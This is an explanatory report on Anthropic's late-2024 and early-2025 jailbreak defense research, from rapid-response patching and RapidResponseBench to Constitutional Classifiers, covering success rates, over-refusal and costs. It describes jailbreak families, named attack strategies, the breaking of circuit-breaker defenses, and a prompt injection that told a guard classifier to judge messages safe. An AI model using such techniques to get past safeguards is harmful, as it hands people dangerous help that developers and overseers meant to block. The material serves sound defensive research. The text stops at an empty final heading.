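# Anthropic's jailbreak defense research, from rapid response to Constitutional Classifiers (November 2024 to early 2025)

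## Jailbreaks and the state of defense in autumn 2024

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published research on two jailbreak defenses. Rapid response means patching a system soon after the first few examples of a new jailbreak turn up. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that engineers train in advance on artificial examples and place around the model. Over the preceding year, attackers had got past several promising defenses. Anthropic had also promised to take certain steps before releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

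### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers train a chat model first to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then to follow instructions, and finally to decline some requests. This last stage, safety training, leaves most of the model's earlier knowledge in place but changes how it tends to respond to a given input. An attacker therefore needs only to find an input that the model fails to refuse.

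*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an influential account of why such inputs exist. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict so that the model doesn't refuse. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. They also describe mismatched generalization, which occurs because the general training data is far broader than the safety data. The model can therefore handle many kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse.

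To test this explanation, they built new attacks from each idea and tried them on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken from the two companies' own red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses), and on over 96% of all the requests tried. The scoring was lenient, counting any on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not fix the problem, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input, which safety training then has to cover. The explanation is still a hypothesis. *Jailbroken* remains the usual starting point, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the specific reasons for these failures insufficiently understood.

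Most known attacks belong to a few families, and attackers often combine them. Role-play attacks give the model a character or a fictional frame in which refusing would be out of place. Encoding attacks disguise the request in a cipher, an unusual format or another language. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with innocent questions and moves toward the forbidden topic over many turns. Other attacks fill a very long prompt with examples of the behavior the attacker wants the model to copy.

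### Two measures that belong together

The basic measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. A second measure is over-refusal, or how often the defense blocks harmless requests.

Suppose a company runs a chemistry tutor for schools, and testers send it 200 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 ordinary homework questions. With no filter, 120 of the attempts work, an attack success rate of 60%. A crude filter that blocks every message containing certain words cuts this to 20 attempts (10%), but it also blocks 600 homework questions (6%). A subtler filter lets 30 attempts through (15%) and blocks 20 homework questions (0.2%). Judged by attack success rate alone, the crude filter is better, and switching the tutor off would be better still, because that rate doesn't count blocked homework questions. At a million homework questions a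 day, the crude filter would block 60,000 and the subtler one 2,000.

Many filters produce a score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as homework questions, and raising it blocks fewer of both. An operator can therefore make either the share of attacks blocked or the share of harmless requests blocked look excellent by letting the other get worse.

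### Guard classifiers and helpful-only models

A developer can add separate classifiers without changing the model itself. An input classifier checks what the user sends and an output classifier checks what the model writes, and each blocks text that looks harmful. The input classifier can act before the model starts writing, so it adds little delay, but it has to recognize harmful requests even when they are disguised. The output classifier can examine the answer itself, but it must either hold the text back until the answer is complete or judge an unfinished answer.

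Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a classifier that can check both a user's messages and an assistant's replies. Meta released it with open weights. It is a small language model built on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its input is a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The probability it gives to that first word serves as a score that can be compared with a threshold.

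For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset of human conversations, had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label the results. They used three quarters of the 13,997 labeled examples for training. In some of these, they removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", which taught the classifier to judge by the list it is given. Users can therefore change the list without retraining the classifier.

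Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on public benchmarks, but those benchmarks test content classification and are weak evidence of how well it would withstand a persistent attacker. Another reason for doubt is Wei and colleagues' argument in *Jailbroken* that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A small guard may fail to decipher an encoded request that a much larger model can easily read.

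Research on such filters also requires a helpful-only model, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as one optimized for helpfulness without any harmlessness training. Such a model can write the harmful examples used to train a classifier. Researchers can also use it as a baseline, comparing what an attacker extracted from a guarded system with what an unguarded one would have provided.

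### The defenses that broke

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed an ambitious defense that targeted a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes, rather than its inputs. They reasoned that the representations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the trick used to elicit it, so a defense aimed at them would also cover attacks nobody had seen yet.

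Their technique, representation rerouting, trains a modified copy of a model on two sets of text. On harmful answers, the training penalizes similarity between the copy's representations and the original's:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{original}},\, r_{\text{copy}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing the representations apart once they reach a right angle. A copy that starts a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it coherently. A second term is meant to preserve normal behavior by penalizing any distance between the two sets of representations on ordinary conversation. Averaged over ten test conditions, the attack success rate on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. A more heavily modified version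 called Cygnet reached 0.8%. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed patching after a few observed attacks, states that people had publicly broken representation rerouting within hours of its release, but gives no reference for the timing. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 July 2024, a few days after the security company Gray Swan AI published the code, reported that an attack guided by the model's internal activations easily got past the defense. That attack requires access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. The post's other result matters more for everyday use. The refusal rate on one benchmark of harmless prompts had risen from 4% to 38.5%, which the tests of ability had not revealed.

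In August, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported attacks that needed no access to model weights. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they hired experienced red teamers to attack four defenses, including representation rerouting and Cygnet, through an ordinary chat window. Up to three red teamers tried each of 240 harmful requests in turn, working independently with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a language model checked the successes. The red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, for which Zou and colleagues had reported 0% success for most automated attacks. Against the other three defenses, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

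Li and colleagues warn that the Cygnet figures are not directly comparable because the set-ups differed. They also tested the defenses without a guard classifier. Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defense, and about nine in ten needed more than one turn of conversation, which the automated attacks did not attempt. Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better than plain representation rerouting, but humans broke it more often. Despite these limitations, the results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of automated attacks was a poor guide to what a patient person could do.

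OpenAI launched GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May 2024. About four hours later, a user known as Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. OpenAI later patched the jailbreak.

Researchers who had spent years on the same problem in computer vision were not surprised. In a July 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that ten years of work and some nine thousand papers had produced "very limited progress" in protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples. These are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a model mistake, for example, a cat for guacamole. Carlini broke one defense from a leading security conference by changing a single character in its test code. The classifier was then only 5% accurate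 under attack, compared with 92% on normal images. The best results on a standard image benchmark had also been flat for about four years, so weak papers were not the only problem.

Carlini expected defenses to be harder to check for language models than for image models. An image defense is easy to check because a program can follow the model's gradients to the most damaging input. Text consists of separate words that can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and no formula can determine whether a text contains usable weapon instructions. Carlini could judge an image defense in two days and knew of no one who could do the same for a language model. But Carlini conceded that text offers far fewer possible inputs than images do, so language models might be easier to defend, even if nobody could tell when a defense had succeeded.

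The pessimism has lasted. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argued that the move to language models had made matters worse. The 2026 version of the paper has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

### What Anthropic had promised

The state of jailbreak defense directly affected what Anthropic could release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), first issued in 2023 and revised with effect from 15 October 2024, Anthropic publicly committed to stricter safeguards for models with certain abilities. One such ability is significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

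Anthropic groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2024 all of its models were at ASL-2, a baseline that included harmlessness training, automated detection of misuse and rewards for people who found jailbreaks. A model past the CBRN threshold would need ASL-3, which has a security standard against theft of the model's weights and a deployment standard against misuse by its users.

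The deployment standard asks whether the system is robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and sets seven criteria:

- a convincing map of the ways an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the system
- several layers of defense, each able to catch what another missed
- red teaming that shows realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract seriously dangerous help consistently
- detection and repair of any jailbreak before it adds much to an attacker's abilities
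- monitoring against signs of trouble specified in advance
- rules for giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards
- equivalent protection where a partner company hosts the model

The policy specified the consequences of failure, though not a number of red-teaming hours or a pass mark. Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking answers on the dangerous subject or having a weaker model give them, but would have to withdraw the model if those measures proved inadequate.

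A jailbreak undermines this arrangement because it gives the user the model's abilities without the safeguards that justified releasing it. In its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic said it hoped the new filters would let it reduce the risk of jailbreaks for models past the CBRN threshold. It already assumed that jailbreaks would occur when it tested models for dangerous abilities. The policy called for running these tests on models without harmlessness training, so that refusals could not hide what a model could do.

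Along with the revised policy, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, with four layers: access controls, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring by more capable models, and detection of new jailbreaks followed by a rapid response. Research over the next few months addressed the classifiers and the rapid response.

### Universal jailbreaks

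By then, Anthropic had settled on universal jailbreaks as the main danger. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes these as ways to bypass a model's safeguards consistently across a wide range of topics. The post announced an invitation-only program that would pay outside researchers for universal jailbreaks of a safety system Anthropic had not yet released. Axios dated the announcement to 8 August 2024 in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In practice, a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

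Sharma and colleagues later defined a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Such a strategy in effect removes the model's safeguards.

Anthropic's researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they worried about non-experts using a model to gain the abilities of an expert. This extra ability to cause harm is called uplift. Someone without training cannot check a scientific claim, so the model's answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon involves many steps, so the jailbreak has to work for most of them. The answers also have to be detailed, because general textbook knowledge is not enough for a beginner to complete a laboratory procedure.

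A test therefore has to measure more than the share of jailbreak attempts a system blocks. A system that blocks 95% of attempts can still fail if one strategy among the remaining 5% gets answers to every question in the domain. Another system might often leak scattered fragments without ever giving a beginner enough to work with. This reasoning assumes that the attacker is a beginner. A trained chemist who lacks a single step needs only one good answer, and a defense against universal jailbreaks may not block it.

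The narrower target fits the advice Carlini gave at the end of the July talk. Carlini warned that anyone who tries to solve a problem that contains the whole adversarial-example problem will lose, and advised looking for one that does not.

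## November and December 2024: patching after a few observed attacks

Even if every known defense eventually breaks, a developer can try to shorten the time each break stays useful. Peng and colleagues built on this idea in *Rapid Response*, posted in November 2024. They aimed to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of successful ones. The team came from Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a program that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security.

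An attacker who fails against a fixed defense can revise the prompt and try again. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested this with two automated attacks that learn from their failures, and both got past Llama Guard 3 and a newer guard that looks up stored safety rules. In a 2025 research agenda, Anthropic noted that people usually think of defense as something to finish before release, and that defenses that adapt to attackers were less explored.

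Fixed defenses also become less effective over time when nobody is targeting them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector each week on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably make it outdated sooner.

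### How RapidResponseBench works

Peng and colleagues built the benchmark RapidResponseBench to compare ways of adapting defenses to observed attacks. It uses six published attack strategies, each with a variant withheld from the defense until testing.

| Strategy | General type | Change in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request until it works | Misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
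| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside an innocent-looking task | A different task |
| Skeleton Key | The attacker asks the model to loosen its rules | A further instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | A long prompt contains many examples of compliance | More examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation escalates over several turns | Encoded user messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | A different code |

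Peng and colleagues drew three separate sets of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and ran the strategies on each set. The first set supplied the examples a defense learned from. The second tested the defense against the same strategies on new requests, and the third tested it against the unseen variants. A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

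The benchmark tests OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. The same guard model, Llama-Guard-2-8B, screens the input to each, so an attack has to get past both the guard and the model. Many-shot jailbreaking at first failed completely because the guard detected the harmful examples in the prompt. Peng and colleagues then exploited the guard's tendency to follow instructions by adding text that told it to judge the messages safe.

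The benchmark measures over-refusal by counting how many queries the system refuses from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, with inappropriate queries already filtered out.

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, but not while the model is writing it. This is plausible if the check requires a slow model or a human reviewer. In the benchmark, however, the defense receives correctly identified attacks, starting with one per strategy. The results therefore measure how well a developer can repair a system after finding a jailbreak, but not how long finding it would take.

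### Jailbreak proliferation and five defenses

Jailbreak proliferation uses a language model to write many variants of an observed jailbreak as extra training data, because a single example is very little to train a classifier on. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal, and asked it to summarize the jailbreak's strategy and then apply it to the new goal. They wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves so that it would not refuse. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different goals.

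If a user hid a request for malware in a film script, proliferation would produce film scripts about identity theft, fraud and burglary. A classifier could learn from these to recognize the disguise whatever the topic. Proliferation sometimes goes wrong, as when an attempt to write a prompt for bomb-making instructions produced a request for a device to warn a neighborhood of emergencies.

Peng and colleagues compared five defenses that use these variants:

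- Regex: Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a text-matching pattern for every jailbreak and variant, with up to five tries to find one that spares known harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern.
- Embedding: a simple statistical classifier judges each prompt by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- Guard few-shot: the system finds the five stored jailbreaks most similar to a new prompt and shows them to the guard as examples.
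- Defense prompt: Claude writes short reminders that neutralize known attacks, and the system adds a suitable one to each new prompt.
- Guard fine-tuning: the developer trains the guard itself on the new data.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. The training set contained about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants for Llama and Mistral, and about 5,000 for GPT-4o, on which many-shot jailbreaking never worked. Peng and colleagues added an equal number of harmless prompts. They then trained the guard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

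$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Peng and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means learning roughly 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They went through the data once, 32 examples at a time, which takes fewer than 400 updates. This training takes little enough computation that a developer could repeat it for every new jailbreak.

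After training, the researchers reset the guard's blocking threshold so that the system refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before. Without this step, attack success might have fallen only because the guard had become stricter with all prompts.

### What one example achieved

With one observed example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the seen strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the three models. The paper's abstract gives the same results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. To convert a percentage into a factor, divide 1 by the share of successful attacks that remains:

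$$\frac{1}{1-0.996} = 250 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1-0.936} \approx 15.6$$

The first result is 250 rather than 240 because 99.6% is rounded. If 500 of every 1,000 attacks had worked before the update, about 2 would still work with the seen strategies and 32 with the variants. The figure for the variants is the better guide to real use because attackers are likely to change a jailbreak that stops working.

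Regex also cut attack success more than 15-fold on the seen strategies after one example. But on the unseen variants, regex and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect than the two defenses that used the guard. Regex patterns depend on specific wording, which an attacker can easily change.

All five defenses refused more WildChat queries than the original system did, but the increase was minimal for guard fine-tuning. This may be partly because Peng and colleagues took the harmless examples for fine-tuning from WildChat, the same dataset they used to measure over-refusal, whereas Meta had probably not trained the original Llama Guard 2 on it.

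Peng and colleagues also measured how much proliferation contributed. To test the defenses without it, they repeated the one observed jailbreak until the training set reached its usual size. On the seen and unseen test sets combined, 12% of attacks succeeded against guard fine-tuning without proliferation, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. Proliferation roughly halved attack success for regex and the embedding classifier. It barely helped the defense prompt, which had outperformed both regex and guard fine-tuning without it.

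Using a stronger model to write the variants made less difference. Attack success against guard fine-tuning was about 40% lower with the strongest model (405 billion parameters) than with the weakest (8 billion), though it didn't fall with every increase in ability. The other defenses improved little. One possible reason is that some capable models are harder to prompt into writing jailbreaks.

### When patching is fast enough

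A developer first has to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring for jailbreaks and rewarding people who report them. They expect monitoring to work better if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

Piet and colleagues built a tool for the same purpose. It separates the disguise in a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, attaches the disguise to several other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. At a 1% false alarm rate, the tool missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector they retrained weekly. But it caught some entirely new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. Piet and colleagues consider it better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining a classifier automatically.

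The update then has to reach users quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training samples. An updated guard is ready 16 to 24 hours after staff confirm the threat, with about two hours of human work. The 16 to 24 hours don't include any time the jailbreak was in use before it was confirmed. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

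Half of Sangfor's generated samples are harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, these harmless samples use the same disguise as the attacks, so the guard cannot simply learn that the disguise is dangerous. Peng and colleagues did not generate matching harmless prompts, and their over-refusal figures may miss refusals of ordinary requests that happen to resemble a jailbreak, such as a novelist's.

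Even a fast patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. If a developer takes three days to find and block a jailbreak, someone who needs a single answer will already have it, while a beginner who needs a model's help for two months will soon lose access and have to find another jailbreak. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in the first case. It is more likely to work when causing harm takes a long series of exchanges, or when attackers first try a new jailbreak on something minor and so reveal it early.

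There is also reason to doubt that the 93.6% reduction would hold against real attackers. Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and most are modest changes, such as a different code or a longer list of examples. Nobody probed the updated guard for weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design jailbreaks around them.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which includes rapid response among the company's safeguards, describes a later test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts written by people and split by date. Training a classifier on variants of the earlier half cut attack success on the later half from 11% to 0.53%, though false positives on a set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This is stronger evidence than results on variants chosen by the researchers, but the people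 who wrote the later prompts were not responding to the updated classifier either. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, while deploying it could take days.

The updates also give attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt the data used to retrain the classifier.

### Defending a single domain

RapidResponseBench covers many kinds of harm. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, December 2024) investigated whether defending against jailbreaks is easier when a developer wants to prevent only one thing, in this case helping a user make a bomb. Sleight, Perez and Sharma worked on both this paper and *Rapid Response*, and Sharma is also the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*.

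Wang and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it gave accurate, usable details that went well beyond an encyclopedia article and were sufficient to make a lethal device. Human judges decided this, because any program that graded the answers could also serve as the filter, which would then automatically get a perfect score. The attackers could see the system's prompts and some of its output probabilities, but not the model's weights.

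None of 321 known bomb-making jailbreaks worked on the GPT-4 or Claude 3 models. A new attack that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand produced dangerous help from every safety-trained model they tested, in 20% to 100% of attempts. They graded only ten answers per model, so these rates are rough.

They also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse attacks, using 3,725 examples from a public benchmark called HarmBench. These versions resisted the known jailbreaks and similar ones that a program generated, but the handwritten attack still succeeded in 10% to 60% of attempts. Rapid response also trains on observed attacks. Such training can protect a model against close variants of an attack but leave it vulnerable to different ones, so the developer has to observe each new kind of attack at least once before blocking it.

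To test classifiers, Wang and colleagues calculated how strict each would have to be to block every successful jailbreak, and what share of ordinary queries it would then refuse. If that share exceeded 5%, they counted the classifier as having failed. All five existing classifiers failed against at least one kind of attack. One of them, GPT-4o instructed to act as a filter, did well against known jailbreaks, automated rewriting and the handwritten attack, but failed completely against prompt injection, in which the text under review contains instructions that the classifier follows.

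Wang and colleagues then built their own classifier, CoT-4o, which reads the user's request and the model's answer together. Software first puts the conversation into capital letters and surrounds it with randomly labeled tags, which makes text in the conversation less likely to be mistaken for instructions. The classifier then reasons through a checklist that begins with signs of manipulation. A separate program blocks the model's answer if any item is marked "yes", or if the checklist has an unexpected format that might indicate tampering.

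Against four of the five kinds of attack, the new classifier would have refused only 0.12% of ordinary queries. Participants in an online challenge found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and Wang and colleagues used those six to improve the classifier's instructions. One part of the comparison favored CoT-4o, because the automated search for attacks on the other classifiers kept only answers that CoT-4o classified as harmful. The search therefore could not find attacks that CoT-4o would also have missed.

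One of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently got past CoT-4o. The classifier gives a verdict without an adjustable score, so an operator cannot make it slightly stricter to catch that attack. The only way to stop it is to block everything, so CoT-4o received the worst possible score on known jailbreaks despite failing on just one. Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifiers caught all 321. Wang and colleagues blamed CoT-4o's failure on the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand and suggested that fine-tuning would make it more robust too.

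## January 2025: how Constitutional Classifiers work and what they cost

Anthropic's researchers first used classifiers that followed written instructions, and had outside organizations and individuals attack them. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers instead. A developer can correct a weakness in a fine-tuned classifier by adding training examples, and the classifier can be a smaller, cheaper model. Sharma and colleagues generated most of their training examples artificially from a written list of rules.

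### From rules to training data

The constitution is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should block and the kinds they should allow. The one published in the paper covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponizing certain restricted chemicals, and allows school chemistry, the safe storage of household products and many other topics. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the list and generates new data from it.

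A helpful-only model writes questions in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A language model filters out refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. The researchers then make many versions of each text by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the instructions that precede the conversation, or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also combine these changes. The meaning stays the same, so each version keeps the original text's label.

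In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a set of forbidden questions to write new attacks, including very long prompts and conversations of several turns. Jailbreak proliferation instead starts from a particular jailbreak that someone has already used. Automated red teaming helped the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the improved system because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to forbidden content and made the training data less reliable.

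The last ingredient is a fixed pool of harmless text, which Anthropic obtained from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

The list of allowed categories is useful even with such a pool available. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the pool without the examples generated from the allowed categories, and found that including those examples improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. Without them, a classifier may give high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, which forces the operator to raise the blocking threshold and let more attacks through.

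The allowed list for chemical weapons includes harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing scams, because the classifier only has to detect one subject and other safeguards deal with the rest. Performance fell when the researchers removed any of the three groups of allowed content: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects. Classifiers also worked better when built from a model that had only learned to predict text than from a chat model, probably because a chat model has already learned a different idea of what is harmful.

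### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, giving its verdict by predicting the next token. It is also trained to block prompts that try to agree on a code with the model or to get an answer that makes no sense without the question. The output classifier could miss these attacks because it reads only the answer.

The output classifier scores an answer as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues built it by adding a small component, called a value head, to a language model. After each token (a word or part of a word), the value head uses the model's internal numbers to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Having the model write its verdict as text was slightly more accurate for outputs too, but the value head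 made it simpler to check an answer as it appeared.

For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the training loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\,p_{T'}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, with weight $\lambda$, which keeps the classifier from overfitting its training labels. The second adds a binary cross-entropy penalty at every token, $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Because the label describes the whole answer, the classifier learns to recognize a harmful answer as early as it can.

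The value of $p$ changes during training. If $s_\tau$ is the score at token $\tau$, then:

$$p_{T'}=(1-\omega)\,s_{T'}+\omega\max_{\tau\le T'}s_\tau$$

At the start of training, $\omega$ is 0, so only the current score counts. By three quarters of the way through, $\omega$ has risen steadily to 1, and from then on only the highest score so far counts.

Suppose a harmless answer of four tokens gets the scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.6. In use, the system would stop the answer at the second token, and the low scores that follow would make no difference.

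| Stage of training | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score ($\omega=0$) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.64 |
| Halfway ($\omega=0.5$) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2.42 |
| Running maximum ($\omega=1$) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.72 |

Early in training, the loss penalizes the classifier only once for the high score. With the running maximum, it penalizes the classifier again at every later token, which matches the damage a false alarm does in practice. Sharma and colleagues did not use the running maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token then provides a signal for adjusting the model, which can make training unstable.

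### What each part adds

To compare the parts of the system, Sharma and colleagues used a random tenth of the prompts from the bug bounty, a program that paid outsiders to attack the prototype. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against the helpful-only model and 14% against the model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%.

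The 16% seems low for a model that never learned to refuse, probably because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so even a full answer contained little harmful information. The comparison also doesn't include the output classifier on its own. That classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, but it might have done better or worse alone.

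Sharma and colleagues then built an improved system to defend Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. They based both classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested them with attacks on ten forbidden questions. They built the attacks by combining published jailbreaks, methods from internal red teaming, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

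One language model decoded any disguised answers, and another compared them with typical answers from an unguarded model. An attempt counted as successful only if its answer addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answers, including two distinct harmful ones. According to Anthropic's announcement, the test used 10,000 prompts, and the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation produced answers to all ten questions.

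The test has two weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within set limits on over-refusal, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new attacks. Also, nobody revised the attacks after they failed.

The researchers also checked whether the output classifier flagged answers too late, after the dangerous part had already reached the user. They cut off each flagged answer at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these partial answers harmful, or 1.17% of the 10,000 attempts. The system missed another 3.3% of attempts altogether.

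### Refusals and computing costs

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The improved chemical-weapons system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the prototype covered a broader range of weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to that broader range, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Most of the reduction therefore came from the better methods, which included a longer list of allowed content, more training data and new thresholds.

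Chemistry users were more likely to notice the classifiers. In 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a standard set of school and college chemistry questions, but 26% of a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so the mistakes seem to be partly due to the classifiers' limited ability.

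The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. In early 2025, Anthropic charged 3 US dollars per million input tokens and 15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it charged 0.80 and 4. The classifiers read both the input and the output but write almost nothing, so the added cost is roughly:

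$$\frac{(19{,}323+607)\times 0.80}{19{,}323\times 3+607\times 15}=\frac{15{,}944}{67{,}074}\approx 23.8\%$$

Reading the input accounts for 97% of the added cost. The classifiers add about 27% to the price of each input token but only about 5% to the price of each output token. The overhead is therefore much smaller for a short question with a long answer than for a question about a long document. The same calculation gives about 89% for classifiers as large as the prototype's, which Sharma and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

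### Into service with Claude Opus 4

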